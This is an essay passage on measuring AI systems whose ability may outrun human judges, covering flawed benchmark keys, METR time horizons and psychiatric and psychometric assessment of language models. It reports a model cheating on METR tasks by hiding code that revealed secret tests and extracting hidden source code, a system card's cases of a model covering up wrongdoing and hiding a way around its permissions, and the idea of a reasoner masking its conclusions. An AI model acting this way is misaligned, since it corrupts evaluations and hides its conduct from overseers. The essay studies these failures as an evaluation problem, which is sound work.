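Some prominent benchmarks have had error rates far above 8%. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's original problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

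According to a breakdown by systems-analysis.ru, 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were deleted. The error rate was no higher in the hardest tier than in the rest, but Epoch deleted 7 of that tier's 50 problems, compared with 5 of the other 300. This may mean that faults in very hard problems are harder to fix, though the numbers are small.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch's finding that the corrections raised the models' scores and left their ranking broadly similar. Higher scores would be expected if the models mostly did not share the answer key's mistakes, since a model that shared them would have lost points when they were corrected. The scores based on the faulty key therefore understated the models' ability but still ranked them roughly correctly.

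An automatic grader can be wrong in the same way as a written key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and a program marks each solution by running tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark) had flawed tests that could reject a correct solution. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that models often failed.

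OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. The flawed tests can therefore bias the scores, which is worse than adding random noise. If a test accepts only the original programmer's fix, a model that remembers that fix can pass, while a model that finds a different but equally good one fails. The model that remembers the fix has the same advantage as the reasoner that shares the mistakes of the people who wrote the answer key.

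### Comparing accuracy without a reliable key

Evaluators can sometimes show that a machine is more accurate than people even when the only available answers come from people. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a method for tasks in which several human annotators sort the same items into categories. The method assumes that each item has a true category that nobody can look up.

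The method first limits how accurate the annotators can be. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Suppose each of them is right with probability *p*. If their successes were independent, both would be right with probability *p*². Xu and colleagues assume that success is, if anything, positively correlated, because an item that one person finds easy is usually easy for others. Both are then right at least that often, so

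*p*² ≤ agreement, and therefore *p* ≤ √agreement

If annotators agree on 81% of items, for example, their accuracy can't exceed 90%. The full version of this bound covers annotators of unequal accuracy and limits their average accuracy.

The second part sets a minimum for the machine's accuracy. Evaluators combine the human answers, usually by majority vote, and count how often the machine agrees with the result. On items where the combined answer is wrong, the machine loses a point if it is right and gains one if it makes the same mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that on these items the machine is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. Under that assumption, its rate of agreement with the combined answers can't be higher than its true accuracy. If this minimum is above the maximum for the average annotator, the machine is more accurate.

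They applied the method to published results on two sets of language tasks. In one, a system sorts sentences from film reviews into two or five categories by how favourable they are. In the other, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The confidence in the last column takes into account the limited number of items.

| Task | Maximum for the average annotator | Minimum for the best model | Confidence that the model is better |
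|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, two categories | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Reviews, five categories | 66.0% | 59.1% | none |
| Sentence pairs | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The maximums in the table are approximations that work best with many annotators, but each review had three and each sentence pair had five. A more cautious formula raises the maximums to 96.0%, 79.0% and 90.4%, and the best models still exceed those for two-category reviews and sentence pairs.

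Xu and colleagues checked their two assumptions on images with known answers. Ten annotators named the most common colour or shape in 100 images, each containing 20 to 40 objects. Both assumptions held. An annotator judged the shape correctly 54% of the time overall and 59% of the time when another annotator was right. When the combined human answer about shape was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time.

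The assumption about the machine is less safe for the language tasks than for the image test, where the models had learned from generated pictures with known contents. Developers usually train a language model on human answers, so it may learn the annotators' shared mistakes. The reasoner that repeats all 8 errors in a 100-question key breaks the assumption completely. The method would give it a minimum accuracy of 100%, although its true accuracy is 92%. Xu and colleagues advise evaluators to check the assumptions against a small set of reliable answers where they can.

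Even when the assumptions hold, the method can only show that a machine beats the average annotator, not by how much. If the majority vote is right on 92 of 100 items, a perfect reasoner agrees with it on those 92, so the method puts the reasoner's minimum accuracy at 92%. A less accurate reasoner could receive the same figure. The method can detect some superiority without impairing the machine, but it can't measure accuracy much above that of the people who made the answer key.

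### Difficulty measured in human hours

Human working time seems to offer a scale with a higher upper limit, because tasks can take a person anywhere from a minute to several years. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this scale for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The model may finish such a task much faster than a person would.

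METR (2026) explains the calculation in an analysis of its own methods from March. Contractors attempt the tasks, and researchers average the times of those who succeed. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the time. If a task takes people a time *t*, the model's chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* is a slope that shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is again the item response model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If *β* is 1, the model completes tasks a quarter as long as its horizon 80% of the time. If *β* is 0.5, it reaches 80% only on tasks a sixteenth as long.

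Unlike separate benchmarks, the time people need to complete tasks gives evaluators a common scale for comparing models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that evaluators usually replace an exhausted test with a harder one whose scores are not comparable. The essay explains that METR timed people on three sets of tasks, which let it put a model that barely wrote coherent paragraphs on the same graph as one that writes complex programs.

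Measuring ability in hours still has a ceiling, set by the longest tasks available. In March, METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test has to include tasks a model can't do, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest available. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

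Near the upper limit of the test, small choices in the analysis have large effects. The March analysis found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. This is because a few failures on easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the estimate to about 7 hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them.

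Human completion times also vary. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also criticises the human sample as small and biased, and the tasks as unrealistic.

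The time a task takes a human may not track its difficulty for a machine evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response models on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard the tasks were for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

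Errors in the human times affect METR's time horizons more than they affect the estimated rate of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the time they take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon changes by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. Evaluators can therefore know fairly well how fast AI systems are improving without knowing how they compare with people. However, METR may have used stronger people for harder tasks, which would distort the trend too, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

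The same tasks can still measure reliability after a model's 50% time horizon has passed their limit. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that plenty of room remains if evaluators demand 80% or 95% success instead of METR's 50%. But bad answer keys become a problem again at very high reliability. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could affect the result. If one task in a hundred rejects correct work, the tasks can't show that a model succeeds more than 99% of the time.

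The same kind of ceiling appears in tests where models must answer immediately, without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra came close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Its 50% horizon is estimated at between 8 minutes and an hour, so the ceiling also affects tests with short tasks.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that gave three very different horizons from the same set of attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to hide code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that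 described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At 2,000 working hours a year, the upper end of the middle interval is almost six years of human work.

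Each rule for scoring cheating attempts measures something different. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, shows how often the model did the task properly, but a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which provide the most information about a strong model.

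METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. The evaluation shows that a capable system can make a test uninterpretable just by finding weaknesses the designers missed, even if it is not superhuman at the tasks.

METR changed its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research, and its full title adds that these are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models did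 worse when the work required judgment. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are good evidence that current models are weak at some tasks that can't be marked automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam similarly uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's graph suggests. But the new tasks introduce a different human limit, which is the judgment of the people marking them. If a model designed an evaluation that was better than METR's researchers could appreciate, they might also call it useless. Nothing suggests that this happened in November, but the marks would be the same if it had.

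### Fields without competition

Manheim uses the history of chess to explain why this problem is easy to miss. He imagines researchers in 1970 testing chess programs that are still much weaker than grandmasters. They ask grandmasters to choose the best move in many positions and mark the programs against those choices. For decades, this test would have ranked the programs roughly in order of strength. By the late 1990s it would have stopped working, because the grandmasters' moves were no longer always the ones that won, and programs that found better moves would have lost marks.

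Chess avoids this problem because programs can play one another, and a game has a clear winner even if no human understands the moves. Manheim says people know from such games that programs became vastly better than the best grandmasters only about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. He argues that this method fails outside competitive fields, where evaluators usually depend on human opinions about the right answer.

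His example is a medical system that chooses treatments better than doctors do. It might recommend a drug that the textbooks advise against, because it has correctly worked out that the drug will help this patient. Doctors would reject the recommendation as a mistake, so nobody would discover that it was right.

When doctors overrule a system to protect their patients, they can completely hide its advantage. Suppose that the system and the doctors disagree about 10 patients in 100, and that the system is right about 9 of them and the doctors are right about the other. If the doctors overrule it every time, the patients do exactly as well as they would have without it, so its measured advantage is zero. If the doctors followed its advice, 8 more patients would get the right treatment.

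The argument is too broad if it means that only competition can test ability above the human range. A clinical trial can randomly assign patients to the system's treatment or the doctors' and compare how many recover, and the people counting recoveries don't need to understand the recommendations. Manheim accepts that driving accidents can be measured and that people can check mathematics. Testing is hardest when there is no contest, no checkable answer and no outcome that evaluators are able or willing to wait for. This is true of advice about a policy whose effects will take fifty years, and it can be true of treatments that look too dangerous for anyone to authorise a trial.

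### Whether harder tests can keep up

One reply to these failures is that evaluators have always built a harder test when the old one stopped working. For example, METR's January update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A month later, METR wrote in its progress report (2026) that it still needed to add much longer tasks, and it added them in November. Epoch added a research-level tier to FrontierMath, and the ARC Prize Foundation is on the third version of its puzzles.

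This record is evidence against the claim that evaluators must impair a reasoner that has outgrown a test. In each case, they changed the test and let the systems perform at full ability. Changing the test will continue to work only as long as people can write problems that the best systems fail and can obtain answers they trust. Marro and colleagues describe conditions under which people could lose that ability. The errors in FrontierMath suggest that people may struggle to obtain reliable answers before they run out of hard enough questions.

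Tests can also become outdated quickly. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the length of tasks in METR's original graph. At that rate, a test whose longest tasks are eight times a model's horizon would last about a year before a new model reached its limit, and it would lose precision earlier. Timing one person on a year-long task takes a year, and a team couldn't save time by dividing up the work because METR wants tasks that don't split into independent pieces. Each attempt would cost about $300,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in a separate study. Evaluators will therefore have to rely more on estimates of human time, which are less accurate than measurements.

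The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test without a maximum score. METR asked six models to reduce the time needed to train a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. It then compared what people and AI systems would have to spend for the same gain. People needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, an estimate METR calls very uncertain. The models were cheaper than people only up to budgets of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. A superhuman system could keep improving the result, so this test has a much higher ceiling than a list of pass-or-fail tasks. But once people can no longer find any improvement, there is no human cost to compare with the AI system's.

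Harder tests also have to be connected to the old ones, or evaluators will know which system is best but not how far it is above people. Evaluators can connect two tests by giving both to the same systems, as long as the old test is hard enough for those systems, and the new one easy enough, to give informative results. If each connection adds an independent standard error of 0.2 units of ability, the combined error after nine connections is only 0.6, so a chain of tests could extend a scale well beyond the human range. This method fails if one generation of systems gets everything right on the old test and everything wrong on the next.

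## Judging the sanity of a reasoner that sees further

When a system answers every arithmetic problem correctly, evaluators can write harder ones, but they can't make a test of sanity harder in the same way. A psychiatrist can assess a patient's astonishing belief without being cleverer than he is, but she needs to know what people in his position ordinarily believe, what evidence he has, and how he responds when she offers more. If a reasoner's ability far exceeds hers, she may be unable to follow its evidence, and it may have good grounds for dismissing her objections.

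### Three standards of sanity

Psychiatrists treat delusions as a main sign of unsound belief. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes them as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. Its fuller definition adds that a delusion is false, rests on incorrect inference and is not ordinarily accepted in the person's culture. A delusion counts as bizarre if it is clearly implausible and others from the same culture cannot understand it. A man with Capgras delusion, for example, believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. The clinical standard therefore depends on how the believer responds to evidence and on what a community finds credible.

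Philosophers have criticised this definition because someone could form and defend a belief exactly as a deluded person does and happen to be right. It is also unclear why sharing a belief with one's neighbours should make it sane. A superhuman reasoner that made a real discovery would believe something almost nobody else believes, and would keep believing it when people objected, because their objections would be mistaken. A judge who couldn't follow the argument would see this as a fixed belief that resists evidence.

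The legal standard for insanity is narrower. Since 1843, a defendant pleading insanity in England has had to show that a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. The United States Code's *Insanity defense* (2021) similarly requires a severe mental disease or defect that left the defendant unable to appreciate the nature and quality or the wrongfulness of his acts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* explains that this standard dropped an older alternative, which covered defendants who could not keep their conduct within the law. Colorado's Supreme Court decided in 1992 that "wrong" refers to society's moral standards, not the defendant's own.

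A capable language model would probably meet the legal standard easily, since it can describe an act and report that most people condemn it. But a system that knew an act was wrong and did it anyway would also meet it, and so would one that could not stop itself. Courts use the standard to decide whether to hold someone responsible for a particular act, which is not what an AI evaluator needs to know.

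By the rational standard, a reasoner is sane if its beliefs fit together and irrelevant details don't sway its judgments. This standard comes from logic and probability theory, so in principle it applies to reasoners of any ability. But psychologists compiled the usual list of biases by studying people, and a machine could have faults that aren't on it.

The three standards can lead to different conclusions. A system might be convinced, against all evidence, that impostors have replaced its users, but still know that harming them would be wrong and draw only valid conclusions from its belief. It would be deluded by the clinical standard and sane by the legal one, and its beliefs may be perfectly coherent.

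The content of a belief doesn't always show whether the mind that produced it is sound. Around 1900, a Choctaw man named Hotema became convinced by reading the Bible that witches were real, and he killed a woman he took for one, believing it was his sacred duty. His lawyers argued that this explanation was evidence of an insane delusion. In 1902, the US Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's instructions to the jury on insanity. Either illness or a sane man's trust in a book could have produced Hotema's belief, and the jury had to decide which one had.

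### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals would not normally put one at that stage. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, but professionals later came to admire it. The part of the program that predicted human moves had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and he eventually lost the game.

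In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant move at 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, the program's estimate of its chance of winning stayed at about 70% and dropped sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that looked senseless and really were bad, and it lost.

Both games contained moves that made experts doubt the program, and play showed that the experts were right in one of them. A single win is weak evidence that move 37 itself was good, since a game contains many moves. But anyone who doubts the move can have strong programs play on from that position hundreds of times, with and without it, which nobody could do to test odd advice about marriage or monetary policy.

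### What one absurd claim is worth as evidence

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to work out how much an absurd-looking claim should count against a reasoner. The figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that 5% of systems are disordered, and that a disordered system makes a claim that judges call absurd in 60% of interviews. If a sound system does so with probability *b*, the probability that a system is disordered after one such claim is

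0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × *b*)

| Sound reasoners who make such a claim | Probability of disorder after one claim |
|---|---|
| 2% | 61% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | about 10% |
| 60% | 5% |

Judges who are used to people might reasonably assume the top row, because sane people rarely say things that strike a psychiatrist as absurd. A sound superhuman reasoner might say such things much more often because it has noticed things the judges haven't. At 30%, an absurd-sounding claim only doubles the odds of disorder, so judges who called the system disordered would be wrong nine times out of ten. At 60%, the claim is no evidence either way.

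More interviews would help if each gave independent evidence. In the 30% case, five absurd claims in a row would then raise the probability of disorder to 63%. But a reasoner's strange claims may all follow from a single insight or a single delusion, in which case five claims provide little more evidence than one.

Nobody knows which row applies. Psychiatrists know roughly how sane people talk because they have met many people whose sanity they had no reason to doubt. Evaluators have no such group of superhuman reasoners, and to assemble one they would already need another way to tell which ones are sound.

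An interview that reveals nothing abnormal can mislead as well. Suppose 5% of systems are disordered, and 95% of sound systems give only sane-sounding answers. If 20% of disordered systems do too, passing the interview lowers the probability that a system is disordered from 5% to about 1%. If disordered systems have learned what sane answers look like and 90% of them pass, the probability falls only to 4.7%. Evaluators have reason to fear the second case, because language models learn from text that includes case studies, clinical questionnaires and advice on how to answer them.

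### Questionnaires and therapy for language models

Researchers have given language models clinical tests, and the results depend heavily on how they ask the questions. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients (*When AI Takes the Couch*, 2025, revised July 2026). They asked the models standard therapists' questions about early experiences, relationships and fears, then gave them more than twenty questionnaires. Claude repeatedly declined the role and said that it lacked feelings.

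The other models described their initial training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as a betrayal. Their questionnaire scores varied widely. The GAD-7 is a seven-question anxiety scale with a maximum score of 21, on which 10 is the threshold for moderate anxiety in people. One version of ChatGPT scored 12 when it received one question at a time and 0 when it received the whole questionnaire in one message. Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised complete questionnaires and then gave healthy answers. Gemini often kept reporting severe symptoms even after it recognised the questionnaires.

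Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because a further experiment held it constant. In 100 sessions, an interviewer adopted one of four manners and then gave the GAD-7 one question at a time. The models named the questionnaire correctly in every session.

| Interviewer's manner | Mean GAD-7 score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
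| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | none |
| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 | none |

A scale that moves from severe anxiety to none when the tone changes isn't measuring a lasting condition of the model, though a person's answers may also shift with the interviewer. The wording is also a problem, because the researchers replaced phrases such as "over the past week" with "over your recent interactions with users", and a model in a fresh conversation generally has no memory of such interactions.

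Khadangi and colleagues think a stable pattern underlies the models' answers. Themes of training, evaluation and constraint appeared in the first answers of fresh conversations, persisted after a direct correction, and returned in a performance review unrelated to therapy. They do not claim that the models suffer. Their evidence for a stable pattern is fairly good, but much of the pattern consists of true statements. Developers do train, test and restrict these systems, and a performance review gives the models a reason to discuss it. Only the shame and fear would suggest a disorder, and those depended on the setting.

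Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models eleven inventories in Russian, three times at each of several settings for output randomness. Scores for personality traits were stable, while those for anxiety and depression varied most. The researchers note that people's symptoms are also less stable than their personalities. This is only a loose parallel, because people's symptoms change over weeks as their circumstances change, whereas the models gave different answers to the same questions without any such change. The study also measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which becomes very large when average scores are low, as they were on some symptom scales.

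The two studies differ on the models' neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions. Fedorinina and colleagues found it high in almost all their models, while Khadangi and colleagues found it comparatively low on a standard inventory. The studies used different languages, questionnaires and models, so each result could be correct for its own conditions. Fedorinina and colleagues caution that their profiles describe patterns of answers and are not evidence of human-like traits.

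### Whether answers match behaviour

A questionnaire can be useful even if a model has no feelings, as long as the answers predict what the model does. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) removed one obvious source of failure by replacing human traits with habits that language models have, such as refusing too much or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The answers formed five reliable factors, so the questionnaire worked well by the usual internal statistics.

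Contreras then collected 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour, which 151 people and several language models rated. The human and machine ratings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, and the uncertainty range included zero. Wordiness was a partial exception at 0.40. A model's test results can therefore be consistent and still be almost useless for judging its conduct.

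*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a better result under narrow conditions. When models answered a fine-grained questionnaire and did the tasks in the same session, their self-reports predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. When researchers put the questionnaire and tasks in separate sessions, the link between self-reports and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) disappeared, but two other links remained. Someone judging a model's sanity would want links that hold across sessions, because models normally describe themselves in one conversation and act in another.

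*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) argues that symptom-like answers do not necessarily reveal the computations behind them. It uses a theory that defines a disorder as a set of symptoms that keep causing one another, trapping the sufferer. Researchers then look for such a cycle in the model's internal processing. This standard is attractive for judging a superhuman reasoner because it depends less on what a community finds credible. However, someone still has to decide which internal states count as symptoms, and a persistent loop of thoughts that support one another could also be a well-confirmed theory.

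### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, included an assessment by an outside clinical psychiatrist. The psychiatrist talked with an early version for about 20 hours, in blocks of four to six hours within a single conversation, using a psychodynamic method: encouraging the model to voice whatever came up and looking for underlying conflicts.

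The psychiatrist found a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with excellent reality testing and high impulse control. The main concerns were loneliness and discontinuity, uncertainty about identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The psychiatrist saw no signs of psychosis and no severe personality disturbance.

The psychiatrist also wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts to provoke psychological defences such as denial and projection, with 75 control prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, scored the replies and detected a defence in 2% of Mythos Preview's, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15% for Claude Opus 4.

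Anthropic calls the work exploratory and says its implications for behaviour are hard to predict. The interviews rest on one clinician's judgment, and the card gives no results from healthy people on the same 475 prompts. A model from the same company scored the replies, and its standard for a healthy reply may be similar to that of the model being tested.

Healthy reasoning is also hard to distinguish from the effects of training. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that interviewed intermediate versions of the model, reports in the same card that the model's behaviour and stated beliefs closely reflect a section of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Successful training of this kind would produce a calm and reflective interview whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound. Eleos also found that the model's stated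 preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. For example, it said it preferred complex tasks but did not choose them over simple ones.

The psychiatrist noted no unethical behaviour. Elsewhere, the card describes rare reckless actions by the model and cases in which it covered up wrongdoing, including one where it hid a way around its permissions. Anthropic says some of its examples come from early internal versions. Twenty hours of conversation could easily miss rare conduct that occurs while the model is working. A clinical interview may reasonably describe how a model talks about itself, but it is a poor way to rule out disordered behaviour.

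### Biases that point the wrong way

Tests for bias depend less on self-description. A common design uses two versions of a problem that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Any systematic difference between the answers is then an error, whichever answer is correct. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) gave 45 language models variations on 220 scenarios written by psychologists and collected 2.8 million responses. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used fewer problems but recorded the direction of each error.

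Kraishan gave seven models 30 business decisions, five for each of six biases. The models chose from a numbered scale of *n* options, ten times for each version. If *C* is the average choice without the irrelevant detail and *T* the average with it, the bias score is

*s* = ±(*T* − *C*) / (*n* − 1)

with the sign chosen so that a positive score means an error in the direction people usually make.

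| Bias | What people tend to do | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates towards an irrelevant number | +0.16 |
| Framing | Choose differently when gains are described as losses | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Escalation of commitment | Keep investing because they have already invested | −0.07 |
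| Availability | Judge as frequent what comes easily to mind | −0.04 |

On an 11-point scale, the irrelevant number shifted the models' answers about 1.6 points in the direction seen in humans, and framing shifted them about 3.4 points in the direction opposite to humans. Only these two results were statistically reliable across the five problems. For loss aversion, confirmation and escalation, all seven models tended to go against the human pattern, but the results varied too much between problems to establish a general effect.

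Kraishan concludes that the list of human biases is the wrong checklist for auditing these models. An evaluator who looked for human-like sensitivity to framing would find none and would miss an error that may be just as large. Kraishan also notes that an agent that simply maximised its expected gain would produce the same loss-aversion reversal on these problems. The largest departure from human behaviour in the study could therefore be sound reasoning, and a more human-like score could be worse.

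*CogBias* (2026) adds a family of biases that come from language model training, and uses tasks whose answers a computer can calculate. This reduces the dependence on human psychology. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) go further and propose profiles designed for machines, which cover, for example, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether users can talk it out of a correct answer. They warn that a model can write "I may be wrong" and still be badly overconfident, so they want tests that vary the situation and record what changes.

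### Interpreting a stranger

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a judge could never find a speaker to be thoroughly irrational. His *Radical Interpretation* (1973) considers how someone could understand a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker accepts, and in what circumstances. Suppose the speaker accepts one sentence whenever it rains. It might mean "it is raining", in which case she is right, or "it is snowing", in which case she is wrong every time. The interpreter can't determine her beliefs without knowing what her words mean, or what her words mean without knowing her beliefs.

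Davidson's solution is a principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, and assigns meanings accordingly. Davidson thought interpretation was impossible without this assumption. If a translation made nearly everything the speaker said false or incoherent, the interpreter would have evidence that the translation was bad or that the speaker had no beliefs to interpret.

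If Davidson's principle of charity is right, judges who find most of a superhuman reasoner's output absurd should first conclude that they haven't understood it. This warning is useful, but it doesn't help them assess a single strange claim. Most of anyone's beliefs are ordinary, such as that chairs have legs and that seven is more than four. A superhuman reasoner could share all of these with its judges and disagree with them on only one subject. The same can be true of a man with Capgras delusion, who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife but may be right about nearly everything else. Both share enough beliefs with their judges to satisfy the principle, so it doesn't settle which disagreement is a delusion.

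Charity can also lead an interpreter to miss a discovery, because someone who prefers readings that make the speaker right by human standards may mistake a new idea for a clumsy statement of an old one. In 1973, Richard Grandy suggested that interpreters instead attribute the beliefs that would make sense for a person in the speaker's position, including understandable mistakes. This works well among people because they can imagine one another's positions. To apply it to a superhuman reasoner, the judge would have to know what makes sense to someone who has seen much more.

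Interpreters of language models don't have to start from nothing, because the models learned human languages from human texts. But Davidson's method needs to know what a speaker really accepts. If a model's statements about itself are as weakly related to its conduct as Contreras found, interpreters will have to give more weight to its choices than to its words.

### How a novice can choose an expert

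Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) discusses a more ordinary version of the problem. Two experts disagree, and a novice who can't judge the subject has to decide whom to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments by people who know the field (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

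A novice can rarely evaluate an argument directly but can notice who answers objections and who evades them. Goldman regards this as indirect evidence of expertise. Relying on it to judge a language model is dangerous, because a system that replies fluently would win the exchange whether its position was a discovery or a delusion.

The value of agreement as evidence depends on how independent the judges are. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, true or false, a thousand of them add nothing to his word. The same applies when ten copies of one model endorse its strange conclusion, and probably to some extent when ten models with similar training do. Contreras found an example on one of the five factors, where the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The model judges' agreement was therefore a poor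 guide to how the models seemed to humans.

Checking credentials and interests helps only a little in judging a superhuman reasoner's sanity. No institution has a long record of certifying such reasoners, and the companies that assess their own systems want to sell them. A model may also be biased towards pleasing its users.

Goldman puts most hope in past records, because a claim that a novice can't check today may become easy to check later. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can go outside and see whether the sky darkens when the astronomer said it would. A run of correct predictions justifies trust in the astronomer, even for people who can't follow the calculation. AlphaGo's victories gave Go players the same kind of reason to take its odd moves seriously.

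However, a good record has to come from the subject in question. Capgras delusion can occur in people who are otherwise healthy, and someone with it might have an excellent record as an accountant. Similarly, a system that had been right about a thousand theorems could still be deluded about its users' intentions. Judging sanity also differs from Goldman's case, in which a novice chooses between two experts. The judge often has to weigh one reasoner against her own sense of the absurd, without knowing whether to trust that sense.

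### Explaining and impairing

A judge who can't follow a reasoner may want it to go more slowly or speak more plainly. Only some ways of doing this impair the reasoner. Suppose it has reached a conclusion that the judge finds absurd. If it keeps the conclusion and adds the steps that lead to it, it has explained itself. If evaluators reduce its computing power until it no longer reaches the conclusion, they are examining a different reasoner. If it still reaches the conclusion but tells the judge something more acceptable, it is masking, and she learns only what it expects her to accept.

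Slowing the delivery of an explanation leaves the reasoning unchanged, but it helps only if the explanation is short enough. At one line per second for eight hours a day, the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take about 590 days to read. Mathematicians who rewrite the argument in ordinary mathematical language explain it without weakening the system that helped find it.

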